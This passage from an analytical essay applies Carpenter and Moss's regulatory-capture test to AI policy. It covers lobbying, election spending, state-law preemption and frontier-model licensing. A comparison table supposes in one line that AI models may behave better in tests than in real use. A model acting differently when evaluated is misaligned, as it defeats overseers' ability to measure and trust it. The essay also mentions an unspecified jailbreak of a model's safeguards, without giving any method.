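# Regulatory capture risks in AI governance under Daniel Carpenter's framework

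## Carpenter's definition of capture and the evidence it demands

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation is directed away from the public interest and toward a special interest, usually the regulated industry. Scholars developed the idea in the mid-twentieth century, largely from the history of American railroads, airlines and trucking. Others have since applied it to banking, oil drilling, medicines and, recently, artificial intelligence. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist best known for his work on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the historian David Moss, both Harvard professors, have argued that people allege capture far more often than they show it. They proposed a definition strict enough that evidence could refute a claim of capture.

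AI shows why a claim of capture needs a test. Critics accuse AI companies of capture when they lobby against a safety bill and also when they ask for a licensing system. In the first case, critics say the company is buying weak rules, and in the second, that it is trying to shut out smaller rivals. Either charge may be right in a given case. But if opposing a rule and requesting one both count as proof, a company's position on regulation can never be evidence against the charge.

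### Stigler's theory and its weak point

The modern theory of capture dates from 1971, when the Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and serves mainly the industry's ends. Government can use its coercive power to help firms by keeping out new competitors, weakening substitute products or holding up prices. Stigler thought most industries would prefer such help to cash subsidies, because newcomers would enter the industry to claim a share of the money. The public pays, but each voter loses too little to have much reason to study the question. An industry with a great deal at stake will study it closely and repay a helpful political party with votes and money.

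Stigler tested this on truck weights. By the early 1930s every American state limited how heavy a truck could be, and the limits varied widely. Stigler found looser limits in states where farms had more trucks, and in states where railroads carried freight over longer distances and so had less to fear from trucks. States with better roads also had looser limits. Stigler took the pattern as a sign that farmers and railroads were getting the rules that suited them. Christopher Carrigan and Cary Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, report a rival reading from Carpenter. Thinly populated states also tend to have long rail hauls, and a heavy truck endangers fewer people there, so a regulator who cared only about safety might have set much the same limits.

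Stigler held that "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects", which means inferring a rule's purpose from who gains by it. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) object to this method with a point from the economist Roger Noll. Every regulation moves income from some people to others, so anyone who looks for winners will find them. Their example is a federal limit on cotton dust in workplaces. The economist W. Kip Viscusi noticed that large firms stopped asking for changes once they had complied, and presumed that they now valued the cost of compliance as a barrier to newcomers. He may have been right, but inertia, public support, or the many points at which American lawmaking can stall would also have kept the rule in place.

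Later events also weakened Stigler's case. Carrigan and Coglianese note that within about a decade of his article, the United States deregulated airlines, trucking and telecommunications, and imposed consumer and environmental rules that industry had opposed. Sam Peltzman, who formalised Stigler's argument, now defends a less absolute version. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), he grants that a rule can do good on balance and still favour large firms. The Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 were meant to make banks safer, but their compliance costs drove many small banks out of the market. In Carpenter's own 2004 model of product approval, large firms also gain advantages without any capture.

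### The three-part test

Carpenter and Moss define capture as a process, or the result of one, in which an industry by its own "intent and action" repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and toward itself. This can happen in the text of a law or in the way an agency applies it. From the definition they derive what an accuser has to supply:

1. an account of the public interest that someone could, in principle, refute;
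2. a shift in policy away from that interest and toward the industry's;
3. action by the industry in pursuit of the shift, with intent, and effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

They call showing all three the gold standard. An argument that lacks one may still be worth making, but its author should make more cautious claims.

The demand for intent is the most contentious part. Carpenter and Moss require evidence of intent because an industry can benefit from a rule for reasons other than capture. The agency may have drifted or made a mistake, or the benefit may be a by-product of a rule that serves the public. Carpenter (2013), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, adds ordinary political representation and the possibility that the industry and the public wanted the same thing. An example of the last is the Federal Radio Commission's refusal in 1927 to widen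 the band of frequencies open to broadcasters, which later scholars treated as a gift to existing stations. Moss and Jonathan Decker reexamined the record and found that every major interest group, from listeners to radio manufacturers, had backed the decision. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the closing chapter of their book, put the evidence for capture in this episode at "essentially zero".

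Motive is not enough to prove capture without intent and action, because almost every regulated firm has a motive to weaken or twist the rules that bind it. Carpenter and Moss compare this to a murder case in which a son quarreled with his father days before the father was killed. Detectives should certainly talk to the son, but the quarrel is not enough to convict him.

The most famous document in the literature falls short in this way. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer soon to become attorney general, advised a railroad president to make use of the Interstate Commerce Act, which had created a federal commission to supervise railroads, rather than seek its repeal. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the "popular clamor" for supervision that was "almost entirely nominal", and that it would increasingly adopt the railroads' view as it grew older. Scholars have quoted the letter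 ever since as proof that the first national regulators were captured. The letter is striking evidence of how one railroad lawyer thought, but as Carpenter and Moss point out, Olney was making a prediction, and the letter doesn't establish that the commission went on to behave as he expected. Establishing that would require the commission's decisions, a standard to judge them by, and evidence linking the railroads' efforts to the outcomes.

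Carpenter and Moss think the case of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided which airlines could enter the American market, comes closest to full proof of capture. Stigler had already noted that the board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Critics widely argued that this served the airlines and not travellers. At Senate hearings in 1975, Donald Baker, a senior antitrust official, blamed the board's use of its discretion and said that regulatory agencies had generally favoured the firms they supervised. People had therefore advanced all three parts of the capture claim. The policy and its harm are fairly plain, but Carpenter and Moss write that "the proof remains elusive" on whether the airlines' own deliberate action brought the policy about.

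### Weak and strong, and three kinds

Carpenter and Moss treat capture as a matter of degree, whereas Stigler's followers tended to treat an agency as either captured or clean. For policy, they distinguish weak capture, where a rule still leaves the public better off than no rule, from strong capture, where it doesn't. Suppose a safety rule free of industry influence would be worth 100 to the public after all its costs. If industry pressure cuts that to 60, the capture is weak, and repeal would lose the public the remaining 60. If pressure cuts the value to minus 10, the capture is strong, and the public would do better to scrap or replace the rule.

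In Moss and Carpenter's simple formula, a rule has benefits B and costs K, and capture takes away a further amount C. Capture is strong when B − K − C falls below a cutoff, the least net value that would justify having the rule. With the invented figures and a cutoff of zero, capture becomes strong once C passes 100. If society required a margin of 20 before it would regulate, capture would become strong once C passed 80. The strength of capture therefore depends on the rule's value as well as the amount of influence. With a cutoff of zero, an industry that takes 400 from a rule worth 1,000 has captured it only weakly, while one that takes 15 from a rule worth 10 has captured it strongly. Moss and Carpenter suspect that most regulation suffers some weak capture and that strong capture is rare, which would make repair the usual remedy.

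Carpenter and Moss also separate kinds of capture that older writers did not distinguish. In entry-barrier capture, Stigler's main concern, established firms obtain rules that keep competitors out. In corrosive capture, firms get rules or enforcement made weaker than the law or the public interest requires. Carpenter and Moss cite federal banking agencies that overrode state mortgage laws in the 1990s and early 2000s, and think corrosive capture is now the more common problem. The distinction explains how AI companies can face two opposite accusations. A company fighting a safety bill might be guilty of corrosive capture, and a company seeking licences might be guilty of entry-barrier capture. Each charge needs its own evidence.

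Cultural capture describes how capture happens, while the other two describe its result. The legal scholar James Kwak describes how regulators come to share an industry's assumptions through common identity, status or relationships. Carpenter and Moss require the same standard of evidence here. They count a change in the intellectual climate that suits an industry as capture only if it harms the public and firms deliberately worked to produce it.

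When capture is strong, the remedy also depends on the kind of capture. Repealing a licensing rule that only protects incumbents lets competitors in. But if an industry has weakened a safety rule until it is worse than useless, repeal gives the firms the fewer constraints they wanted, and the public needs a new rule or a new agency instead. Moss and Carpenter cite the Minerals Management Service, the offshore-drilling regulator that the US government broke up and replaced after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. The agency is a better example of the remedy than of capture, because Carrigan's chapter in the same book attributes much of its friendliness to oil companies to voters and elected legislators.

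### Why an agency might resist

Carpenter's *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of drug regulation at the FDA, offers an explanation for why industries so often fail to capture their regulators. Carpenter traces the agency's power chiefly to its reputation, meaning the differing beliefs that Congress, doctors, scientists, patients, drug companies and other audiences hold about it. That reputation can greatly affect companies. In an interview, Pharmaceutical Executive's *Science and Politics at the FDA* (2010), Carpenter described firms dropping promising drugs midway through trials because they expected the FDA to refuse them. An agency with that kind of standing risks losing it by giving in to industry, since doctors and legislators who stop trusting its judgement will stop deferring to it. Dovilė Rimkutė (2022), in *Reputation and bureaucratic politics*, notes that a reputation for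 technical competence can also help an agency repel attacks from interest groups. Carpenter argued that capture fails to explain most of the FDA's history, because the drug industry and the American Medical Association strongly opposed many of the powers it gained. But Carpenter conceded that things had changed since the early 1990s, and that the fees companies pay the agency had fed the perception that it served them.

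### Is the test too strict?

One difficulty is that people disagree about what the public interest is. David Freeman Engstrom observes in *Corralling Capture* that one can present nearly any policy as serving it. Some would measure the public interest by what democratic majorities repeatedly choose, others by the costs and benefits that economists calculate. Carpenter and Moss accept either standard so long as the accuser states it openly and defends it. In a later essay for ProMarket, Carpenter suggested a more concrete test: whether the agency has departed, in the industry's favour, from statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. This works fairly well for corrosive capture of an existing law. It is less useful when an industry has shaped the statute itself, which Carpenter and Moss also count as capture, and a field as new as AI has fewer settled statutes to measure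 against. A departure from the statute also does not establish its cause, and Carpenter acknowledged in the same essay that there were too few systematic studies separating industry pressure from other explanations.

The intent requirement will also miss real cases of capture. Firms seldom write down that they mean to harm the public, and many surely believe that what suits them suits everyone. Engstrom adds that researchers may have been looking in the wrong place. Formal rulemaking leaves a public record, but a decision not to bring an enforcement case may leave almost none, so influence would be easiest to hide there. Carpenter and Moss accept that they may under-diagnose capture, but argue that over-diagnosis is currently far more common. The radio case and others in their book lend this some support, but a handful of re-examined cases cannot establish how often each error occurs. When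 intent cannot be proved, it seems fairest to treat the charge of capture as unresolved.

In *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of the book, Philip Wallach of the Brookings Institution calls the definition "exceptionally demanding" and notes that its authors concede in a footnote that even their best case does not quite meet it. Other contributors to the book use the word much more freely. Susan Webb Yackee, for instance, infers capture at the Department of Transportation from industry's heavy and consistent influence on its rules, without saying what the public interest required. Wallach objects that her data cannot distinguish a captured agency from one that business had persuaded with good arguments.

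Wallach's larger complaint is about the accusation's political effects. To call an agency captured is to accuse it of bad faith in the language of social science, without having to show that its policy is wrong. Anyone who defends the policy becomes a suspect too. In the 1970s the charge helped the case for deregulation, and Wallach thinks the new version is meant to help the case for more regulation. Richard Posner, another contributor, wondered whether to retire the term. Moss and Carpenter reply to Posner that firms now mostly try to weaken rules, and that a definition broad enough to include this keeps the term useful. Their reply does not address Wallach's worry that the term is used loosely. The first part of their test is a better answer, because it requires an accuser to say what policy the public interest called for and to defend that view against people who disagree.

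## How AI companies press for weaker rules

Corrosive capture of AI policy could happen through ordinary steps. A company knows more about its models than the officials who want to regulate them, so officials depend on it for information, and it can influence which dangers they discuss. When they draft a rule, the company's lobbyists bring objections and alternative wording. If enough of these efforts succeed, the rule ends up weaker or the agency enforces it less. But companies that give officials sound advice take the same steps, so anyone alleging capture also has to show that the result was bad for the public.

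### What policy experts reported

The most detailed account of these steps comes from Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, who carried out 17 interviews about US policy in January and February 2024. Two were with a current and a former congressional staffer, five with researchers, and ten with people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, including four based in Europe. The team did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI models, the kind that can handle many different tasks. In each interview, the lead author showed the expert a table of ways an industry can influence policy, then asked which mattered most in AI and whether any were missing. The experts most often named these six:

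| Channel | What it involves | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and remedies officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping what researchers study or conclude, and policy through them | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding information or releasing it selectively | 9 |
| Status | Winning deference through technical or social prestige | 7 |
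| Media capture | Influencing coverage through sponsorship, events and relationships | 7 |

Academic and media capture are indirect, because companies influence researchers or journalists, who then influence policymakers. The other four act on policymakers directly. Four experts named donations and gifts as important, and only one named deliberate delay.

Wei and colleagues define capture as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence. Unlike Carpenter and Moss, they do not require intent. Under their definition, a company could capture officials by giving well-meant advice that leads to a bad rule.

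The experts gave examples of how companies managed information. OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, and firms revealed little about their training data. Companies also picked out examples of responsible AI use to suggest that officials had less need to step in. To influence the agenda, they told policymakers that regulation would make America lose an "AI arms race" with China, or that safety and innovation were in conflict. They also published voluntary safety policies that could become the starting point for law, though Wei and colleagues note that self-regulation can often be beneficial. Some steered discussion into engineering detail, which a former congressional staffer compared to arguing with the military about its own statistics.

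Lobbyists then take these arguments to officials. One expert said that elected officials feel they have to meet lobbyists because refusing looks like a snub. Trade associations generally lobbied against any regulation of general-purpose AI, according to a congressional staffer, and their position can look like an industry consensus. An expert at a European think tank described attempts to weaken the EU's AI Act by widening its open-source exemption. Companies had also tried to raise the computing threshold above which a model counts as advanced, so that fewer models would qualify.

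Interviewees said less about weak enforcement, because governments had few AI rules to enforce. One grantmaker recalled that Facebook had let advertisers target housing ads by race, and said that officials, lacking the understanding and capacity to apply old rules, had let technology companies break them for years. Such incapacity is a serious failure, but it is one of the explanations Carpenter and Moss want ruled out before anyone alleges capture.

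The findings on status are harder to test. Experts described executives who dismissed outside critics as out of date and argued that the engineers who build AI are not afraid of it. One expert thought that politicians adopted executives' views partly to be close to "the cool tech CEO". The experts also worried that university researchers needed companies' money and computing power, and would choose questions useful to whoever supplied them. The former staffer said that companies can affect which academics get heard, without persuading anyone, by supporting those who already agree with them.

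Experts disagreed about the revolving door, the movement of staff between government and the industry it oversees. Two cited Cédric O, a former French official who joined the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company from parts of the AI Act. Another mentioned that a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had become a Microsoft executive. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. Others didn't think the revolving door was a major issue yet, though some expected it to become one when regulators had more power. Companies had also paid for technical staff in congressional offices. The former staffer said this expertise sometimes made the most extreme regulation less likely, which could mean that the industry had bought influence or that better-informed offices had dropped bad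 ideas.

Most of the experts feared that rules would be too weak or absent. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. Most did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured, and Wei and colleagues caution against concluding that it was.

The counts show in how many interviews people treated a channel as important, not how much influence it had. Showing people a list probably made them more likely to mention what was on it. The sample was not random, and the study covered a period before the United States, Britain or the EU was enforcing rules for general-purpose AI. Leaving out company employees avoided some self-serving answers, but those employees would know most about what the companies intended.

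Wei and colleagues' main proposals would reduce officials' dependence on industry. Governments would fund more technical expertise of their own and public computing infrastructure, and provide independent funding for universities, think tanks and auditors. Civil society groups would get access before officials write a first draft, when one expert thought influence mattered most. Wei and colleagues also suggest stricter limits on jobs after government, independent review of rules, and disclosure of events such as the dinners where one expert had seen gift limits "stretched to their broadest definition". Most of the experts doubted that transparency would be enough, and many thought little could be done about cultural capture. Wider consultation also slows policy down, and limits on hiring may keep out people who understand the technology.

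### News reports and public comments

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) reaches a much darker conclusion, that policymakers should treat the industry's power as an emergency. The researchers listed 27 mechanisms of capture, drawing on earlier research, media reports and ten months of weekly expert meetings, then looked for them in 100 news articles. Twenty-five of the articles came from their own collection, and 75 were Reuters reports published around the negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 instances, and only 11 articles contained none. The most common kinds were efforts to shape public debate and either breaches of existing law or disputed readings of it. In 16 articles someone argued that regulation stifles innovation, and in 15 someone complained of red tape.

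Much of what they counted, such as exaggerating what AI can do and disregarding copyright law, would not be capture under Carpenter and Moss's test. Breaking copyright law does not in itself change the law or its enforcement in a company's favour. The categories were also difficult to apply. Two people labelled each article separately, and they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They then settled their differences by discussion.

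News coverage is good evidence of what companies say in public and which tactics reporters notice, but much weaker evidence of how common a tactic is. Birhane and colleagues found lobbying in 40% of the stories about capture that they had collected themselves, but in only 3% of the Reuters reports. Lobbying is surely more common than the Reuters figure suggests, because private meetings seldom make the news. The researchers acknowledge that their study does not measure the extent of capture or connect the mechanisms to regulatory outcomes, so their count can't establish whether capture is an emergency.

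Public comments show more closely what companies tell officials. US agencies generally invite written comments before they make a rule, and often when they are only gathering information. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests from ten agencies, and used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. The study is relevant to the theory of information capture, in which companies gain control of a decision by supplying more technical material than anyone else can.

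In comments of the same length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations included 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as businesses did. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did, so firms may be leaving legal citations to the associations that represent them. Businesses were not unusual in citing their own work. Some 38 organisations of various kinds accounted for 55% of all self-citations. When businesses cited their own research, however, 64% of it had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with about 39% for universities.

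Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that comments alone are a means of information capture. That seems right given what they measured, but citations are only a rough measure of information. A company can describe its unpublished test results without citing anything, and the researchers left out reports attached to comments, which might contain some of the most technical material. They also did not examine whether the agencies changed their rules. Their result is compatible with the interviews, in which only one expert mentioned swamping officials with information, while 13 mentioned advocacy, much of it in private.

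### Money for lobbyists and elections

The number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose 120% between 2022 and 2023, and industry hired 85% of them, according to figures that Wei and colleagues cite. The industry also spent money on elections through super PACs, committees with no spending limit. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats in the 2026 midterms, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

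The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another major donor. The network said in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Citation Needed, which tracks technology money in politics, reports that the network's PACs raised $75.1 million and notes that an affiliated nonprofit does not have to disclose its donors.

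Some of the industry's money goes to groups that support stronger safeguards, including a rival network called Public First. WYSU (2026) reported that Anthropic had given $20 million to a nonprofit related to the network. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the use of its donations on elections, but that its chief executive gave the network $1 million himself. Sledge's analysis of federal filings shows that the two networks together spent $50.7 million on primaries.

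Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, and was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but, as Stan notes, the winner had also campaigned on AI safety, so opponents of regulation in the industry gained little.

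In South Carolina, two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million backing the Republican senator Darline Graham, more than they spent on any other competitive race in the general election. She lost to a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". Graham ran about 10 points behind her party's candidate for governor, according to *In Democrats’ second Senate flip of the night* (Gioino, 2026), so she may have been a weak candidate, and her loss doesn't prove that voters were rejecting the AI industry.

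Election spending is good evidence of action and often of intent, since Leading the Future states its aims openly, but it is poor evidence that policy shifted. The money can still have an effect when the candidate it backs loses, if other politicians fear being the next target. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, attributes much of the cryptocurrency industry's leverage in Congress to this fear, and thinks the industry's defeats in November have reduced it.

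### The campaign to override state AI laws

Like Leading the Future, a wider industry campaign is seeking a single rulebook. It is pressing for federal preemption, in which federal law or executive action overrides state laws. Carpenter and Moss name this kind of preemption as a tool of corrosive capture, and they give a closely parallel example in which banking agencies overrode state mortgage laws. The AI campaign is fairly well documented publicly, so it's a good case for the three-part test.

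The test begins with the public interest, where the companies have a serious argument. A developer usually releases the same model in every state, and fifty sets of audits and reports could cost a great deal without making the model safer. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 AI bills introduced in the states in 2025, 131 of which became law. It estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions, and that about $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. A budget estimate like this also doesn't include the harm that state laws might prevent.

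The argument for one rule does not settle how strict the rule should be, so a critic could propose that a federal law should not leave people less protected than the state laws it displaces, unless those laws cost more than they are worth. Evidence about costs and harms could refute a claim that a law fails this standard. The ten-year ban on state AI laws that Congress considered in 2025 would probably fail, because it offered no federal safeguards. A bipartisan House draft of June 2026 is harder to judge. It would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, but Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reported that it would also have made large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks. One safety group thought this was not enough, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state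 laws* (2026).

The next step is a shift in policy, which the campaign has so far failed to get from Congress. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the ten-year ban from a budget bill. The sponsors of the June draft introduced the FRONTIER Act the next month. It would have barred states from adding new duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting. In November one of the sponsors, Lori Trahan, announced a revision that would let more protective state laws survive. The industry has also lost in the states. CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law in May 2026, but he signed it.

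The industry has had more success with the White House. A December 2025 executive order directs a Justice Department task force to contest states' AI laws and denies some federal broadband money to any state whose laws count as "onerous", according to Broadband Breakfast. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The White House also pressed a Utah legislator, Doug Fiefia, to drop an AI transparency bill, though Fiefia went on to win a state Senate race, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). The order is a real shift towards what the industry wanted, but it does not itself repeal any state law, so its effect on the public depends on how courts and state legislatures respond.

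The last part of the test is whether the industry acted with intent and plausibly caused the shift. Companies and their trade groups have publicly asked for preemption, so action and intent are easy to show. They have also had good access to the people writing the laws. Shaw (2026) reported in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* that a dozen congressional aides flew to Austin to meet executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia and other companies that favoured preemption.

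The weakest part of the case for capture is the claim that the industry caused the order. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) notes that the Trump administration had staked much of its economic programme on AI. The administration therefore had its own reasons to dislike state regulation. When Leading the Future launched, Fortune (2025) reported that the group would align itself with the position of David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser. That suggests the two sides already agreed, but it doesn't show who had persuaded whom. To prove causation, a critic would need something like early drafts, records of meetings, or testimony that officials had planned a milder policy before companies intervened.

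On this evidence, the push for legislation is at most an attempt at corrosive capture, and the charge against the executive order is plausible but unproven. The companies' response to future bills could reveal more about their aims. Opposing Trahan's revision would prove little, because the revision would leave different rules in different states, which is what the companies say they object to. Opposing a strict national standard that replaced state laws would be strong evidence that they wanted more than uniformity, because a strict standard would make the rules just as uniform as a lenient one.

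## Licensing frontier models as a barrier to competitors

A company can also gain from a strict rule if its competitors find the rule harder to meet. Under a licensing system, a developer would need a regulator's permission to train or release a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time). Critics think licensing could lead to entry-barrier capture. Few of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed mentioned this risk, but it has been central to the debate over licensing since 2023.

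### How a licence protects established firms

Much of the cost of getting a licence is fixed. A developer has to run the required tests, document them and employ people to deal with the regulator, and this work costs about the same however much the model earns. A hypothetical cost of $20 million a year would be 0.1% of revenue for a firm with revenue of $20 billion, but 50% for a firm with revenue of $40 million.

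Delay also hurts small firms more. A large company can keep selling its existing products while officials review the next one, but a start-up with a single product earns nothing from it until officials approve it, and its investors may not wait. In AI, a few months of review could leave a model out of date before it reaches customers.

The choice of tests could also favor established labs. Officials who know less than the companies about testing would probably start from the tests that leading labs already use. Those labs have the staff and software to run them, which a newcomer would have to acquire. Some tests might also be designed for developers that can monitor how people use their models, which a company can't do if it publishes its model's weights, the learned numbers that let anyone run the model.

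Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson made a similar argument in the R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”* (2023). They expected incumbents to help design the first rules and benefit from raising their rivals' costs. They also thought that an agency devoted to one industry is especially easy to capture, because the agency and the incumbents both prefer to avoid disruption from new developments. Such capture could leave the public worse off than having no AI agency, which would make it strong capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense.

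### How a neutral regulator can favour incumbents

These advantages could arise even if no company had lobbied for the licence. Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, showed this with a mathematical model of drug approval. Earlier researchers had found that large drug companies got faster approvals than small ones, and that innovation fell more at small firms after 1962, when Congress began requiring proof that drugs were effective, not only safe. By Stigler's reasoning, such patterns point to capture. Carpenter asked whether they would also appear under an agency that no firm could influence more than any other.

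In the model, the agency doesn't know how dangerous a new drug is and learns from trials. The harm observed by time t is X(t) = μt + σz(t), where μ is the drug's true danger and σz(t) is random noise. Patients and companies press for early approval. But approving a harmful drug would damage the agency's reputation, and a later recall would not repair it, so the agency waits for more information even after the drug's expected benefits exceed its expected harm. It approves only when its estimate of the danger falls to a cutoff, which is stricter while the agency is still very uncertain.

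That uncertainty shrinks as S(t) = 1 / (1/s + t/σ²), where s is the agency's initial variance. Carpenter assumes that some firms make safer drugs than others, and that the agency learns about each firm from its past applications. A drug from a familiar firm therefore starts with a smaller s. Suppose, with invented figures, that s is 1 for a familiar firm and 2 for a newcomer, and that σ² is 6. After three periods of trials, the newcomer's variance is 1 / (1/2 + 3/6) = 1, the same as the familiar firm's initial variance. If the two drugs are equally safe, the agency can expect to approve the familiar firm's drug sooner. Familiarity can also outweigh a worse-than-average safety record, up to a point.

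Early entrants also gain because the agency takes longer to review later drugs, even when they are better. Patients with no treatment press hardest for a new drug, so the agency gains most from approving the first one for a disease. The shorter reviews for early entrants favor large companies, which tend to enter new markets first.

Carpenter concluded that an advantage for large firms is not enough to infer capture. If the leading labs prospered under an AI licence, a critic would still have to rule out the possibility that a neutral regulator simply knew those labs better. The familiarity effect would probably carry over to AI, since OpenAI or Anthropic would have submitted many models before a newcomer submitted its first. The early-entrant effect depends on organised patients who have no alternative, and they have no obvious counterpart among chatbot users. An actual agency could still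 be captured, and Carpenter notes that political influence could add to the advantages in his model. The right remedy depends on where the advantage comes from. Stricter lobbying rules would not reduce an advantage that came from familiarity, but free testing for newcomers might offset it.

### What approval regulation needs

Twenty years later, Carpenter took up AI directly in *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024). The paper defines approval regulation as a regime in which a regulator requires a firm to run tests, then uses the results to decide whether the firm may take the next step, such as releasing a product. Many rules have only one of these elements. A government can require companies to report test results without having the power to block a release, or it can require a fee or a form for market entry without requiring any tests.

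The two powers reinforce each other. Because a drug company can't sell without approval, it tests more than it otherwise would and follows the regulator's methods closely. It also has reason to stay in good standing because it will seek approval for future drugs. Most of the cost comes from the tests rather than the decision, so the fixed-cost objection is especially strong against approval regulation.

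Carpenter and Ezell then list the conditions that make the system workable for drugs, and compare them with frontier AI:

| Condition | New drugs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A definable product | A specific molecule | A model that others can alter by further training or by adding software around it |
| Identifiable firms | A known sponsor for each application | Well-known developers for now, but many firms that adapt or deploy their models |
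| Measurable risks | Harms such as liver damage, which trials can count | Possible harms with no precedent, and models that may behave better in tests than in use |
| Visible testing | Registered trials with outside scientists | Patchy documentation, which developers often keep private |
| Visible development | Insurers and doctors who avoid unapproved products | Large training runs that computing providers might notice, but also labs abroad |

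They think enforcement and the measurement of catastrophic risk are the weakest points. Researchers running a drug trial can count cases of liver damage among thousands of patients, but nobody has a comparable sample of AI catastrophes. Testers also tend to look for failures they have already imagined. For example, the stress tests that regulators ran on financial firms before the 2008 crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Enforcement is difficult even for the FDA. For drugs approved in 2008, companies had completed only 26 of 85 promised follow-up studies five years later.

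A licence might also have to begin earlier than a drug approval does, because someone could steal a dangerous model before its developer released it, whereas a failed drug poses little danger in storage. That risk is an argument for requiring permission to train a model or run a large data centre, but newcomers would then face the barrier before they had anything to sell.

Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval regulation may depend partly on an oligopoly, an industry with only a few firms, though they say nobody has proved this. Officials can watch a few large companies more easily than hundreds of small labs, and large companies can afford compliance departments. Carpenter (2024) was more direct in an earlier draft, *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, writing that feasibility "is higher with fewer producers". This makes critics' worry about concentration more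 serious, because a regulator that finds a small industry easier to supervise has its own reason to limit entry, apart from any pressure from the labs.

Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval regulation, but they propose learning from lighter rules first, such as registration and incident reporting, as the United States did with drugs. From 1906, federal officials could remove dangerous drugs from sale, but drugs did not need approval before sale until the 1930s. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge a weakness in this plan, which is that a catastrophe could happen before regulators have learned enough.

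### From a Senate hearing to the Fable shutdown

The licensing debate began in earnest on May 16, 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability. Senator Dick Durbin called it "historic" for companies to ask for regulation. Thierer and Chilson saw the warmth between Altman and the senators as a bad sign. Microsoft also proposed licensing that year, but so did Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute, two advocacy groups with no models to sell, so support for licensing is weak evidence that a supporter wants to exclude competitors.

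Congress did not create a licence, but in 2026 the White House issued an executive order that set up voluntary testing of new frontier models. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that the order disclaims any intention to create a licensing regime. But when Anthropic moved to widen access to its Claude Fable and Mythos models, the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using them, even those living in the United States. Anthropic found the ban too complex to enforce and shut the models down for everyone. Fable returned weeks later with tighter safeguards, after private talks between the company and the White House. OpenAI also delayed a release, reportedly at the White House's request.

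The Cato Institute calls the result "a licensing system in disguise". Companies don't know what would make a model too dangerous to release, and according to Cato the government justified the controls with verbal evidence and no expert report. Cato also dislikes FDA-style approval, but argues that it would at least require officials to give reasons and allow appeals. The controls met only part of Carpenter and Ezell's definition of approval regulation, because the government had a veto but no rule specified the tests or tied the decision to their results.

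The episode looks more like political control of firms than capture by them. The government took a leading company's product off the market against its wishes, and Cato's account does not identify any company that persuaded officials to do so. However, another private organisation had reported the jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, that prompted the concern. If that organisation was a competitor trying to get Fable withdrawn, the episode might fit entry-barrier capture, but showing this would require its communications with officials and some evidence that they would otherwise have left the model alone. Capture could also develop later, because when companies negotiate clearance in private under an unpublished standard, a well-connected firm can get easier treatment without outsiders noticing.

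### What the labs asked for in late 2026

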